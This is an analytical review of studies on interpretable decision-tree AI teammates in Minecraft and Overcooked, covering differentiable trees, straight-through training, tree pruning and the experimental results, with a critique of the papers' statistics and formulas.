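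One likely reason is that people could take their time reading before they answered the questions, whereas they built in Minecraft under time pressure. This would explain why only one of the studies found that people lost time, but the two differ in too many other ways to establish it.

The results for trust also differ. Some of the Minecraft participants trusted the partner more with the tree, while the average trust score in Silva and colleagues' larger study was 61.0 with a tree and 63.1 with no explanation, which was not a significant difference. Each Minecraft participant tried all three displays, whereas each person in the larger study rated only one kind of explanation. Direct comparison makes small differences in opinion easier to detect, but it also helps participants guess what the researchers are interested in.

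Silva and colleagues asked participants to rate how clear and usable the explanations were, rather than testing their understanding as SAGAT does. The questionnaire had 30 statements and a maximum score of 210. Decision trees averaged 164 and no explanation averaged 158, again not a significant difference. Probability scores were rated lowest, at 145, and counterfactual explanations highest, at 177. Only counterfactual explanations were rated significantly higher than no explanation.

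People who gave higher ratings also answered slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.15). Silva and colleagues treat this as evidence that explainability improves performance, but the groups did not differ in accuracy. A simpler reading is that people who were good at the questions also found the explanations easier to follow.

A decision tree that leads neatly to a wrong answer may also make that answer seem better reasoned than it is. For each question, participants rated how far they agreed with the agent's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, agreement averaged 10.8 in the decision-tree group, compared with about −14 in both the group that saw a table of how much each detail in the description mattered and the group that saw a sentence naming the most relevant detail.

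This finding is tentative, so Silva and colleagues present it in an appendix. It comes from a single rating measure, and the tree group did not choose the wrong answers significantly more often. The statistical test also treats every rating as independent, although each person rated about five wrong suggestions. People who tend to agree with everything therefore count several times, which probably makes the p-values of about 0.02 too low.

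The study has limited relevance to teammates because its trees were not policies. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand to support the answer the agent was going to suggest, even when that answer was wrong. They also told participants that a different agent was advising them on each question, so nobody had a reason to build a mental model of any one agent. The Minecraft tree determined what the partner did, so a player could use it to predict the partner's next action. The larger study is better evidence about the diagram as a format, and it gives little reason to think that presenting an explanation as a tree is enough to improve performance.

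### Moving the explanation to after the game

If people lose time by reading during play, they could read afterwards. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool for this. In an after-action review, which is common in military and medical training, a team discusses a task it has just finished to work out what went wrong. The group includes researchers from both the Minecraft and Hanabi studies.

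Gu and colleagues rebuilt the house-building task in a browser-based version of Minecraft, so people can take part from their own computers with little or no setup. They adapted the 2021 decision-tree partner for it. The partner still can't place blocks and still works through five phases, but it now changes phase when the house reaches set stages of completion. The program records every change in the partner's position, inventory and action, along with the current phase and the active branch of the tree.

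After a game, the person opens a page with synchronised videos from both players' positions. Markers on the timeline show when the partner made each decision. A chat window next to the videos connects to GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. With each question, the program sends the model a description of the task and the partner's policy, the record of the game, and the current time in the video, so the person can ask about "this moment" without describing it.

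Gu and colleagues give an example in which the partner keeps chopping wood even though the person already has enough for the whole house. The person notices this in the replay and asks which phase of the tree the partner was in. The answer helps them understand why the partner kept chopping, so they can plan around it in the next game. During play, the person would have had to notice the problem, find the active branch and work out the reason while building.

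The disadvantage of a review is that people have to remember what they learned, and they can't check the partner's current branch when they are unsure what it will do. The Minecraft tree display showed that branch. A review is also less useful for a team that will work together only once, whereas a display can help in the first game.

Another risk is that the chat window's answers may be wrong. A tree diagram shows the rule the partner actually follows, but a language model generates its own account of the rule and the game. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gave clear but not consistently accurate explanations of robots' logs. Giving the model the active branch and phase should reduce the guesswork, but the model has no access to the videos, so it can't check its answers against what happened on screen.

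Gu and colleagues have not yet tested the tool with people. They propose an experiment in which participants build three houses with the partner, and only some use the tool after each build. The researchers would also introduce random faults into what the partner perceives, decides or does, and see whether people can identify them. This would address a gap in the 2021 experiments, where the partner had no deliberate faults. But the experiment would compare using the tool with having no review at all, so it would not show whether reading a tree after the game works better than reading it during play.

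## 2020 to 2024: training a decision tree to be a partner

Paleja and colleagues wrote the Minecraft partner's trees by hand. For the 2024 cooking study, they trained the tree by reinforcement learning, so it learned its policy from the rewards it earned in practice games. They could not simply replace the usual neural network with an ordinary decision tree, because the standard training method only works on policies that can change gradually.

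### Why small adjustments don't work on an ordinary tree

Most reinforcement learning of this kind relies on gradients. For each adjustable number in the policy, the program estimates how much the expected reward would change if that number changed slightly. It then adjusts every number by a small step in the direction that should increase the reward, and repeats this many times.

A yes/no test gives the program no useful gradient. Suppose a tree tests whether the pot contains more than 1.5 onions, and the pot contains two. The answer is yes, and it stays yes if the program moves the threshold to 1.4 or 1.6. The tree's action doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. When the threshold reaches 2, the answer becomes no and the action changes abruptly, but the gradient before that point doesn't indicate that a change is near. Choosing what to test presents the same problem, since there is no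 halfway point between testing the pot and testing the partner's hands.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) describes how earlier researchers tried to avoid gradients. Some grew the tree piece by piece and never adjusted it as a whole. Others learned a new tree from scratch each time the policy improved, which is slow and may never converge.

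Researchers can also train another agent first and fit an ordinary tree to a record of its decisions. Silva and colleagues tried this on cart pole, a standard task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. The fitted tree averaged 66 points, compared with 500 for a neural network.

### A tree with soft tests

Silva and colleagues used a differentiable decision tree, a design that Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko published in 1999 for learning from a fixed set of examples. Each test in the tree gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

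```
y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α (w·x − b)))
```

- x is the list of features that describe the current state of the game.
- w is a list of weights, one for each feature. To get w·x, the program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.
- b is the threshold that this sum has to pass.
- α sets the steepness. With a very large α, the formula is almost a yes/no step, and with a small one it is a gentle slope.
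- y is the probability of taking the "yes" branch. It is 0.5 when w·x equals b.

A soft tree combines the action probabilities from all its leaves instead of following a single path. The program multiplies each leaf's action probabilities by the probability of reaching that leaf, then adds the results. For example, in a tree with one test, where y is 0.6, the "yes" leaf might give a 90% chance of getting an onion and the "no" leaf 20%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%.

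A small change in the threshold now has a small effect. The gradient of that 62% with respect to b is −α × y × (1 − y) × (0.9 − 0.2), which is about −0.17 when α is 1. If getting an onion turned out better than expected, the program can lower b by 0.1 and raise the chance of getting one by about 1.7 percentage points. The same method works for the weights and the leaves, so the program can improve every part of the tree at once.

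Silva and colleagues also examined which kind of reinforcement learning suits such a tree. In Q-learning, each leaf stores an estimate of the future reward from each action, while in policy-gradient methods it stores the probability of choosing each action. They set up a tiny task with four positions in a row and rewards in the middle two, and used a tree with a single test, whose ideal threshold was 2.5.

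With Q-learning, the updates fell to zero at five thresholds, only one of which was ideal, so training could stall at a bad one. With a policy gradient, the updates fell to zero at a single threshold, about 2.47 or 2.54 depending on the starting position. This calculation covers one very small problem with the leaves already set correctly, so it gives a reason to prefer policy gradients but doesn't prove that Q-learning must fail. The 2024 cooking partner learned by a policy-gradient method.

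### Turning soft tests back into hard ones

A soft tree is almost as hard to read as a network because each test mixes all the features and every leaf has some influence on every action. Silva and colleagues hardened the tree after training to make it readable. They kept only the feature with the largest weight in each test, replaced the slope with a yes/no step, and reduced each leaf to its most likely action.

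In a questionnaire, Silva and colleagues asked 15 participants to work out by hand what a cart-pole policy would do in five situations. The participants were significantly faster with a hardened tree than with a small neural network, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier. Participants also rated the tree as easier to interpret and use. Tracing a policy on paper is much easier than using it during a game, but it still requires a tree with hard tests.

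The hardened tree is a different policy from the one that was trained. For example, a test might have weights of 2 for "the pot needs an onion" and 1.5 for "the counter is empty", a threshold of 1, and an α of 1. If the pot is full and the counter is empty, the weighted sum is 1.5, and the soft test gives "yes" a probability of 62%. Hardening keeps only the pot condition, so the sum is 0 and the answer is "no". A change like this near the top of the tree can send the agent down the wrong branch.

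This matters more on some tasks than others. The score of Silva and colleagues' balanced tree barely changed on cart pole, from 500 to 499.5, but fell from 97.9 to −88 on Lunar Lander, where the policy fires thrusters to land a spacecraft.

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, dealt with this by making the tests hard during training as well. Their method makes the decision with a hard test but calculates the gradient from a soft one, a technique called the straight-through estimator. They illustrate it with a single test on two features, with feature values of 2 and 3, weights of 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and an α of 1.

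1. The program finds the largest weight, ignoring minus signs. That is the 2 on the first feature, so it sets the other weight to zero for this decision.
2. It calculates 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and puts this through the sigmoid formula, which gives a 95% probability of "yes".
3. Since "yes" is more likely than "no", it rounds the answer to a plain yes and follows that branch alone.
4. When it later calculates gradients, it treats the answer as the unrounded 0.95, which still has a slope.

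The last step uses a small piece of algebra:

```
answer = hard + soft − stop(soft)
```

The "stop" function leaves a number's value unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when calculating gradients. In the example, the answer is 1 + 0.95 − 0.95, which is exactly 1. But the hard answer's gradient is zero and the program ignores the stopped term's gradient, so only the soft answer's gradient remains. For the threshold, this is about −0.05, which is enough for the program to determine which way to move it.

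The choice of feature works the same way. The second feature has no effect on the current decision, but its weight still receives a gradient. If that weight grows larger than the first feature's, the tree starts testing the second feature instead. At every stage, a reader could write the test as a question such as "is the first feature greater than 0.5?", where 0.5 is the threshold divided by the weight.

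The gradient is only an approximation, because it is calculated for a soft test while the tree used a hard one to make its decision. A step that would improve the soft version could make the real policy worse. The table shows how well the approach worked in four simulated driving tasks. Each score is the average reward from five training runs. All the trees have a fixed output at each leaf, and those in the first three columns have 16 leaves.

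| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree hardened after training | Hard tests during training | Tree copied from a network | Large network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane-keeping | 464.7 | −43,526.0 | 374.2 | 395.2 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 120.9 | 68.1 | 120.5 | 121.5 | 121.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,248.0 | 664.5 | 1,271.7 | 1,249.4 | 1,011.9 |
| Figure-8 | 1,033.2 | 322.9 | 1,003.8 | 1,113.8 | 1,104.3 |

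Training with hard tests avoided nearly all of the damage, but the resulting trees weren't clearly better than trees trained to copy a network through DAgger. In this method, the network keeps supplying the right action for situations the tree reaches. The copied trees scored higher in three of the four tasks, although DAgger requires a good network to copy.

Paleja and colleagues conclude in the 2022 paper that their trees match or outperform large networks. That conclusion depends partly on trees whose leaves each hold a small formula instead of a fixed output, such as a formula that sets the steering angle from the car's position in the lane. The best of those trees averaged 476.6 at lane-keeping, almost as high as the network. The cooking partner's leaves have no formulas, so it is more similar to the trees in the table, which scored well below the network at lane-keeping. None of these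 tasks involved a human teammate either.

Researchers have since found a way to train hard trees without softening them. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a method that repeatedly improves the tree using standard techniques for fitting trees to numerical values. The method performed about as well as VIPER, an established method for copying a network into a tree. In 4 of the 17 environments, at least one of the tree methods outperformed the networks.

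### The cooking partner's inputs and leaves

For the 2024 study, Paleja and colleagues adapted the straight-through method to a game with a small set of actions and called the result an interpretable discrete control tree (IDCT). It takes the 13 yes/no features of the kitchen, coded as 0 or 1, and outputs macro-actions such as "get an onion".

Each leaf holds a probability for every macro-action instead of one fixed choice. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that people might find fixed actions easier to understand, but they dropped fixed actions because trees that used them did not reach similar performance in training. They report this in a footnote, without scores or an explanation.

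One probable cause is a lack of exploration. A policy-gradient method learns by trying different actions in the same situation and comparing the rewards. If a leaf always gives the same action, the method has no rewards from other actions to compare.

Random choice within a leaf also helps a small tree cover more of the job. A two-leaf tree with one action per leaf can do only two things, but the partner in the example kitchen from the start of this report has to do three: get onions, get dishes and put them on the counter. If one leaf chooses randomly between two actions, the tree can do all three, although the partner will sometimes fetch the wrong item.

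Giving a leaf some probability of another action can also keep the partner from getting stuck. If the leaf's only action is to put an onion on a full counter, the partner will keep trying until the person clears a space.

Paleja and colleagues could have trained the tree with probabilities and then kept only the most likely action at each leaf. That would have brought back the earlier problem, because people would have played with a different partner from the one that was trained.

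### Learning beside one simulated cook

The tree learned by playing with a second agent that stood in for the human player. Both started untrained and learned at the same time, each from its own record of the games. The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. This is the quantity that the program maximises, as Paleja and colleagues print it:

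```
average of min( r × A,  clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )  +  sum over leaves of λ|a|
```

A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation. The ratio r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. If an action worked well, A is positive, and raising r increases the objective. The "clip" part removes any further gain once r exceeds 1 + ε, which stops a few lucky games from changing the policy drastically. If ε is 0.2, for example, there is no gain from raising a 50% probability above 60% in one update.

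Because both agents learned together, the tree could develop the same weakness as the 2019 self-play agents. For instance, it might always leave onions at one end of the counter because its practice partner had learned to look there.

### A penalty that may have had no effect

The last term in the formula is supposed to make the partner more predictable. Paleja and colleagues describe it as penalising leaves that spread their probability over many actions. In this term, a is the probability distribution at a leaf, |a| is its L1 norm, and λ is a small constant, which they set to 0.0001.

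As written, the term can't do that. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the probabilities at a leaf are never negative and add up to 1, so the norm is 1 for both a decisive leaf (90% and 10%) and an undecided one (50% and 50%). For a tree with 256 leaves, the term is 0.0256 whatever the leaves contain. Because it is constant, its gradient is zero and it doesn't influence training.

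The plus sign is also odd. The program maximises the formula, so a penalty should have a minus sign. Machine-learning software usually minimises a loss instead, which gives a penalty a plus sign, so the printed formula may mix the two conventions. If the term is a constant, its sign makes no difference.

The term could have an effect if the program applied it to the raw scores that a leaf stores before it converts them to probabilities. Scores of 2 and −2 give probabilities of about 98% and 2%, while scores of 1 and −1 give 88% and 12%. Larger scores can therefore make a leaf more decisive, which leads to these possibilities:

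| What the term measures | Added to a maximised formula, as printed | Subtracted, as a true penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities | No effect | No effect |
| Raw scores | Tends to make leaves more decisive | Makes leaves less decisive |

Only the version with raw scores and the printed plus sign does roughly what Paleja and colleagues describe, and it fails when a leaf's scores are all positive, because they all grow by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same. But the paper defines a as the distribution itself, which puts the term in the top row. Its description of the training doesn't show which version the program used, and it doesn't compare trees trained with and without the term.

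A penalty on entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, would have matched the description. Entropy is 0.33 for the 90/10 leaf and 0.69 for the 50/50 leaf, so the program could have penalized them differently.

The trained leaves may still give one action most of the probability, because PPO itself shifts probability towards actions that bring more reward. But the penalty is not good evidence that the partner became easier to predict.

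### Pruning a tree by hand

A tree with hundreds of leaves is too big for anyone to study between rounds, so Paleja and colleagues made theirs smaller after training. Their method, contextual pruning, removes branches that no state of the game can reach, either because a feature can't take the required value or because a test higher up the tree already rules the branch out.

An invented tree for the example kitchen has one branch of each kind. Training can set the thresholds to any value, even though every feature is either 0 or 1.

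```
Test 1: Is "partner holding something" above 0.6?
  yes -> Test 2: Is "partner holding something" above 0.3?
           yes -> A: put it on the counter
           no  -> B: get a dish
  no  -> Test 3: Is "pot needs an onion" above 0.5?
           yes -> C: get an onion (90%) or get a dish (10%)
           no  -> Test 4: Is "dish on the counter" above 1.2?
                    yes -> D: get an onion
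                    no  -> E: get a dish
```

The program starts at the top and works down one level at a time, keeping track of the range of values that each feature could still have:

1. At test 1, "partner holding something" can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The threshold of 0.6 is inside that range, so both answers are possible and the test stays.
2. Test 2 comes after a "yes" to test 1, so the feature must now be between 0.6 and 1. The threshold of 0.3 is below that range. The answer is always yes, and nothing can reach leaf B. The program replaces test 2 with leaf A.
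3. At test 3, "pot needs an onion" can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The test stays.
4. At test 4, "dish on the counter" can't be more than 1, but the threshold is 1.2. The answer is always no, and nothing can reach leaf D. The program replaces test 4 with leaf E.

The pruned tree has three leaves instead of five:

```
Test 1: Is "partner holding something" above 0.6?
  yes -> A: put it on the counter
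  no  -> Test 3: Is "pot needs an onion" above 0.5?
           yes -> C: get an onion (90%) or get a dish (10%)
           no  -> E: get a dish
```

A check of every possible input confirms that the partner behaves as before. The table omits the feature for a dish on the counter because its value cannot change the answer to test 4.

| Partner holding something? | Pot needs an onion? | Leaf in the full tree | Leaf in the pruned tree |
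| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes or no | A | A |
| No | Yes | C | C |
| No | No | E | E |

The probabilities at leaf C are also the same, so the two trees are equally predictable. Contextual pruning doesn't change the policy, whereas hardening a soft tree changes some decisions, and cutting branches that the game rarely reaches would sometimes make the diagram wrong. This also means that contextual pruning can't correct a bad policy, and the partner in this example still fetches too many dishes while the soup cooks.

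The paper's procedure can leave some useless tests in the tree. If the threshold in test 2 were 0.8, the program would keep the test because 0.8 is between 0.6 and 1. But a feature that can only be 0 or 1 must be 1 by that point, so the answer would still always be yes. The extra test would make the tree longer without changing its behaviour.

### From 256 leaves to two and three

In both kitchens, training started with a symmetrical tree of 256 leaves and 255 tests. The tests were in eight levels, so each decision went through eight of them. Paleja and colleagues report that after pruning, the tree for Forced Coordination had two leaves and the tree for Optional Collaboration had three.

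A two-leaf tree contains one test, so in Forced Coordination the partner's choice of macro-action depended on only one of the 13 features. In Optional Collaboration, it depended on at most two. Any other variety in the partner's behavior came from the probabilities at the leaves or from the route planner, which responded to where the players were.

Paleja and colleagues write that pruning made the models 64 to 128 times smaller "in tree depth", but those figures fit the number of leaves, not the depth. Going from 256 leaves to two is a 128-fold reduction, and going to four is a 64-fold reduction. The three-leaf tree is about 85 times smaller. Depth fell eightfold in Forced Coordination, from eight levels to one, and fourfold in Optional Collaboration, from eight to two.

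Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 leaves in Forced Coordination, and the larger ones reached higher rewards. They suggest that a small tree may not have the "representational power" to learn a good policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 256-leaf tree could be pruned to two leaves without changing its policy. Training was apparently less likely to produce that policy when it started with a small tree.

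Their other explanation fits better. It is an analogy with the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large neural network is easier to train because it contains many smaller networks, one of which may happen to start in a good position. If a tree with a single test starts by testing the wrong feature, the right feature's weight has to overtake the wrong one's before the tree can use it, and the approximate gradients may not change the weights that way. A tree with 255 randomly chosen tests starts with about 20 for each of the 13 features, so training can build on the branches that already work, and pruning can remove the rest.

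There is little evidence for this. Paleja and colleagues report that larger trees did better but give no scores for each size, and they chose the final settings by trial and error. In the 2022 paper, Paleja and colleagues found only a slight improvement on Lunar Lander when they increased the number of leaves from 2 to 32, although those leaves contained formulas that could compute more of the decision.

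The final trees may be small because gradient-based training settled on a crude policy, rather than because the kitchens needed only simple partners. The trees did score lower than the networks in simulation. A person could write a richer tree from the same 13 features, and in 2026 researchers had a language model write one for a similar game. In the 2024 study, only the participants with the editor could add the missing branches.

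## 2024: five kinds of partner compared in Overcooked

The trained trees had only two or three leaves, so people had plenty of room to improve them. In the 2024 Overcooked study, Paleja and colleagues gave one group of participants an editor for changing the tree. They compared this group's scores with those of four others: people who could read the tree but not change it, people whose partner retrained its own tree, people who never saw the tree, and people who played with a neural network.

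### Five groups, eight rounds each

The researchers recruited 50 people and randomly assigned ten to each kind of partner. In each kitchen, the four groups with decision-tree partners started with the same trained tree.

| Condition | Partner | What happens between rounds | Can the partner's policy change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editable tree | Trained tree | The person edits the tree, then views the result | Yes |
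| Self-updating tree | Trained tree | The program retrains the tree, then the person views it | Yes |
| Visible tree | Trained tree | The person views the tree | No |
| Hidden tree | Trained tree | The person sees a transition page | No |
| FCP network | Neural network | The person sees a transition page | No |

Everyone played four rounds in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration, with the kitchens in random order. The researchers told participants to score as high as they could in the last round in each kitchen, the "performance round", so they had a reason to experiment in the earlier rounds.

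The participants were 18 to 32 years old, and most were engineering students. On average, they rated their familiarity with video games at 73 out of 100 and played for about four and a half hours a week. Sessions averaged 71 minutes, and people who had a tree to study or edit tended to take longer.

Nobody could see or change a tree until after round one, so all four tree groups began their first kitchen with the same partner and no view of its policy. Differences between those groups in that round can only come from chance, including which people were in each group. People with the editor therefore had only three opportunities to improve their partner before the round that counted.

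### What the editor allowed

The editor started with the trained tree. People could add or remove tests, change which feature a test used, choose different actions for a leaf, and adjust the probabilities of those actions. The tree could be up to four levels deep, with at most 16 leaves. Editing had no time limit, and people saw the finished tree before they played again.

In the example kitchen, the partner kept fetching dishes while the soup cooked. A person could try to fix this by adding a test:

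```
Is the partner holding something?
  yes -> put it on the counter
  no  -> Does any pot still need an onion?
           yes -> get an onion (90%) or get a dish (10%)
           no  -> Is there a dish on the counter?
                    yes -> get an onion
                    no  -> get a dish
```

The partner now fetches one dish and then collects onions for the next soup. But nothing in the tree makes it stop, so during a long wait it could fill the counter with onions instead of dishes. The editor's depth limit leaves room for one more level, so the person could add a test for an onion on the counter. They would still have to choose a harmless action for the partner when the counter already holds both a dish and an onion.

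Anyone who overlooked this problem would discover it only in the next round, because the editor didn't simulate the new policy or check it for mistakes. Paleja and colleagues suggest adding both features. Paleja's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), gives an earlier account of the study and describes the editor as "cognitively challenging".

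Participants disagreed about how usable the editor was. Usability scores averaged 58.25, with a standard deviation of 27.61. Paleja and colleagues treat scores above 75 as good and scores below 35 as poor, and some participants gave scores in each range. The average is uncertain with so few people, but the wide spread suggests that the editor suited some far better than others.

### Five minutes of retraining

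The self-updating tree used a shortened version of the clone-training method from 2019. After each round, the program did the following:

1. It used the recent games to adjust a model of how this person played, by behaviour cloning.
2. It retrained the tree for five minutes by reinforcement learning, with the model standing in for the person.
3. It tested the new tree in simulated games with the same model. If the new tree scored higher, it replaced the old one. If it scored lower, the program discarded it.
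4. It showed the person the current tree before the next round.

This gave the program very little data and training time. One round contains 200 timesteps of human play, while Carroll and colleagues used about 18,000 per layout for their clones. Retraining was limited to five minutes, less than 1% of the roughly 12 hours it took to train the original tree. Paleja and colleagues chose the limit to keep the sessions short and acknowledge that the retrained policy might not improve.

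Discarding worse trees protects the team only if the model resembles the person, because a tree can do well with a poor model and still be a worse partner for the person.

Paleja and colleagues don't report how often a new tree replaced the old one. If the program discarded every new tree for some participants, those people had the same partner for all four rounds. Their experience would differ from the visible-tree group's only by a five-minute wait between rounds.

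### Scores in the best round and the last round

Paleja and colleagues used each person's best score from the four rounds in a kitchen for their main analysis, and the score from the last round for an analysis in the appendix. The table gives the p-value for each significant difference, with a dash where they report none.

| Comparison | Forced Coordination, best round | Forced Coordination, last round | Optional Collaboration, best round | Optional Collaboration, last round |
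| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network above editable tree | < 0.001 | < 0.01 | – | – |
| Network above self-updating tree | < 0.01 | – (0.0275) | < 0.001 | < 0.01 |
| Network above visible tree | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.001 | < 0.01 |
| Network above hidden tree | < 0.05 | < 0.01 | < 0.001 | < 0.01 |
| Editable tree above self-updating tree | – | – | < 0.05 | – |
| Editable tree above visible tree | – | – | < 0.05 | Significant, no p-value given |
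| Editable tree above hidden tree | – | – | < 0.05 | – |
| Visible tree compared with hidden tree | – | – | – | – |

The group averages appear only in charts, so the reported tests show which groups differed but not by how many points.

In Forced Coordination, the network group had higher best scores than every tree group. It also led in the last round, although its advantage over the self-updating tree narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.025, which the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. The network was already the stronger player in simulation, so these results don't show that people work badly with trees in general.

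The p-values also show roughly how the tree groups ranked. The test for this kitchen compares the groups' average ranks, and each group had ten people, so a smaller p-value means a larger gap. In the best-round analysis, the group with the editor was furthest behind the network, and the group with the hidden tree was closest to it. The tree groups did not differ significantly from each other, but nothing in this order suggests that reading or editing the tree helped.

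Yet Paleja and colleagues report that several people with the editor beat the network group's maximum score in rounds three and four, so some edits were very successful. Since the editor group still ranked so low on average, most of its other members must have done poorly.

A bad edit can sharply lower the score in this kitchen because neither player can serve a soup alone. If the partner stops passing items across the counter, the team scores almost nothing. However, a bad edit can't reduce someone's best score below their score in round one, when they had not yet edited the tree for that kitchen. The group may also have ranked low because it happened to include weaker players, or because people got less practice with any one partner. Someone with a fixed partner had four rounds to get used to it, whereas someone who edited the tree had to adjust to a different partner each time.

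In Optional Collaboration, people with the editor did better than the other three tree groups in the best-round analysis. The network group also beat those three groups, but it did not score significantly higher than the editor group. The test could easily miss a moderate difference between two groups of ten, so this result doesn't establish that an edited tree is as good as the network.

The last-round results are less favourable to the editor, which had a significant advantage over the visible tree but not over the hidden or self-updating tree. Paleja and colleagues state in their abstract that trees with interactive modification can outperform trees alone. For the comparison with the visible tree, both analyses support that claim in Optional Collaboration, but neither does in Forced Coordination.

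Using the best of four rounds may have favoured the editor. People who kept changing their partner probably had more variable scores than people whose partner stayed the same, and more variable scores tend to have higher maximums. For example, if two groups both average 200 points and their scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations between rounds of 20 and 60 points, people's best rounds will average about 221 points in the first group and 262 in the second.

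The last round is a better test of whether editing helped than the best round, because it matches the goal that the researchers gave participants and avoids the bias of picking out a high score that might be due to luck. The best round is still a useful measure of what someone can achieve with the editor, since a person who finds a good tree could keep it.

That analysis has a weakness too. In Optional Collaboration, Paleja and colleagues adjusted the last-round scores for several characteristics of the participants. The reported degrees of freedom imply seven terms besides the group comparison, which is a lot for 50 people. They say they used gaming experience and familiarity with decision trees, but they don't list every adjustment. They also don't mention adjusting for each person's round-one score, which would have helped to separate the partner's effect from differences in skill.

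Seeing the tree made no significant difference to the score in either kitchen, and Paleja and colleagues conclude that displaying the tree alone did not directly improve performance. This fits the Minecraft building times, but in Overcooked people could study the tree between rounds, so reading time is a less likely explanation for the lack of benefit.

### Familiarity with decision trees

In Optional Collaboration, people more familiar with decision trees improved more from the first round to the last (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the last round. Paleja and colleagues suggest that interacting with a readable policy may be more useful to people with an engineering background.

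The evidence that familiarity with decision trees helps people use one is indirect, because these results combine all five groups, including people with the hidden tree or the network, who had no tree to read. Someone who knows about decision trees may also be good at spotting patterns in a program's behaviour or planning efficient routes, which would help with any partner. The researchers would need to find a stronger effect in the groups that could see a tree, and they report no such comparison.

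Other personal characteristics gave less consistent results. In the thesis, Paleja writes that extroverts, experienced gamers and people familiar with trees were better at creating strong partners. The 2024 paper reports no significant effect of gaming experience on last-round scores. Its only personality result is a possible link between conscientiousness and improvement in Forced Coordination, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. Participants completed a questionnaire on five personality traits, so one weak association could easily be due to chance.

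### Improvement over four rounds

Paleja and colleagues also tested whether each group improved between round one and round four. No group improved significantly in Forced Coordination. In Optional Collaboration, only the editable-tree and self-updating groups improved significantly (p < 0.01 for each).

In a group of ten, a p-value below 0.01 on this test means that at most two people scored lower in round four than in round one, and that any drops were small compared with the other participants' gains. One or two exceptional players therefore cannot account for the improvement in these groups.

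It is less clear that the changing trees caused the improvement. Paleja and colleagues tested each group separately and don't report whether these two groups improved more than the others. A group with a fixed tree might have improved almost as much and just missed the threshold.

Another of their tests suggests that the kitchen affected how much people improved. They compared changes in score between the two kitchens and report χ²(1) = 20.48. If they calculated this from each person's change, it corresponds to 41 of the 50 participants improving more in one kitchen than in the other. That kitchen was presumably Optional Collaboration, where the only significant gains occurred. Only 20 people had a partner whose tree could change, so at least 21 of the 41 had a partner with a fixed policy. Optional Collaboration is larger and has more recipes, which may have given everyone more to learn.

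The result for the self-updating tree is especially hard to interpret. The group improved, but it did not score significantly higher than the visible-tree or hidden-tree group in either analysis. It may have started with a low score and caught up. All the tree groups started with the same partner, so a low first score could be partly due to chance, and scores that start unusually low tend to rise even if nothing else changes.

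### Tuckman's stages of team development

Paleja and colleagues interpret these changes using a model that the psychologist Bruce Tuckman published in 1965. It describes four stages that a group of people goes through before it works at its best. On their project page, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) explain the stages as follows:

- In forming, the members don't know each other and are still working out how to collaborate, so performance drops.
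- In storming, they continue to learn about each other and begin to establish roles and strategies.
- In norming, they work together more smoothly and performance improves.
- In performing, their roles and strategies are in place and performance reaches its peak.

The researchers associate the gains in Optional Collaboration with norming. They also apply the model to the editor group in Forced Coordination, whose average score fell after the first round and later rose. They interpret the fall as forming and storming and suggest that the team was moving into norming by the last round.

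Four rounds are too few to support this interpretation. The rise and fall in Forced Coordination is an average over ten people, and the group showed no significant improvement overall. A few bad edits in round two or three could produce the same curve. The instruction to maximise the last score could also produce it, because it gave people a reason to try risky changes early and return to something reliable at the end.

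The model also makes few predictions that these scores could contradict. Falling scores fit forming or storming, rising scores fit norming, and flat scores could mean that the team hasn't left its current stage. Paleja notes in the thesis that teams may skip stages or move back and forth between them, so almost any short series of scores could fit the model.

Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that applying the stages to these teams is also an assumption. In a group of people, every member can learn about the others and change roles. A partner with a fixed tree can't do either, so any development in those teams has to come from the person. A program that retrains its tree can adapt, but it doesn't negotiate a role with the person.

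A better test would measure what is supposed to change at each stage. After every round, the researchers could ask people who was responsible for each job, then check whether the answers became more stable and matched what the partner did. They could also keep adding rounds until scores stopped rising. Paleja and colleagues recommend experiments with more rounds and leave open whether the upward trend would have continued.

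### How people rated their partners

People's ratings of the partner and the collaboration did not differ significantly between groups in Forced Coordination, even though the network teams scored higher there. In Optional Collaboration, Paleja and colleagues found these differences:

| Scale | Significant differences |
| --- | --- |
| Fluency | Editable tree above self-updating and hidden trees (p < 0.01 for each); network above hidden tree (p < 0.05) |
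| Trust | Network above self-updating and hidden trees (p < 0.05 for each) |
| Partner's contribution | Network above self-updating and hidden trees (p < 0.05 for each) |
| Good traits as a teammate | Editable tree above self-updating and hidden trees (p < 0.05 for each); network above self-updating tree (p < 0.05) and hidden tree (p < 0.01) |

Paleja and colleagues conclude that interacting with the tree significantly improves fluency and how positively people see their partner. But none of the significant results involves the tree that people could read but not edit. People who could edit the tree did not rate their partner significantly higher than people who could only read it, so the ratings don't show a separate benefit from editing.

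Seeing the tree did not significantly improve the ratings either, although it did in the Minecraft study. One reason may be that each person in the Overcooked study experienced only one condition, so they couldn't compare the partner with and without its tree.

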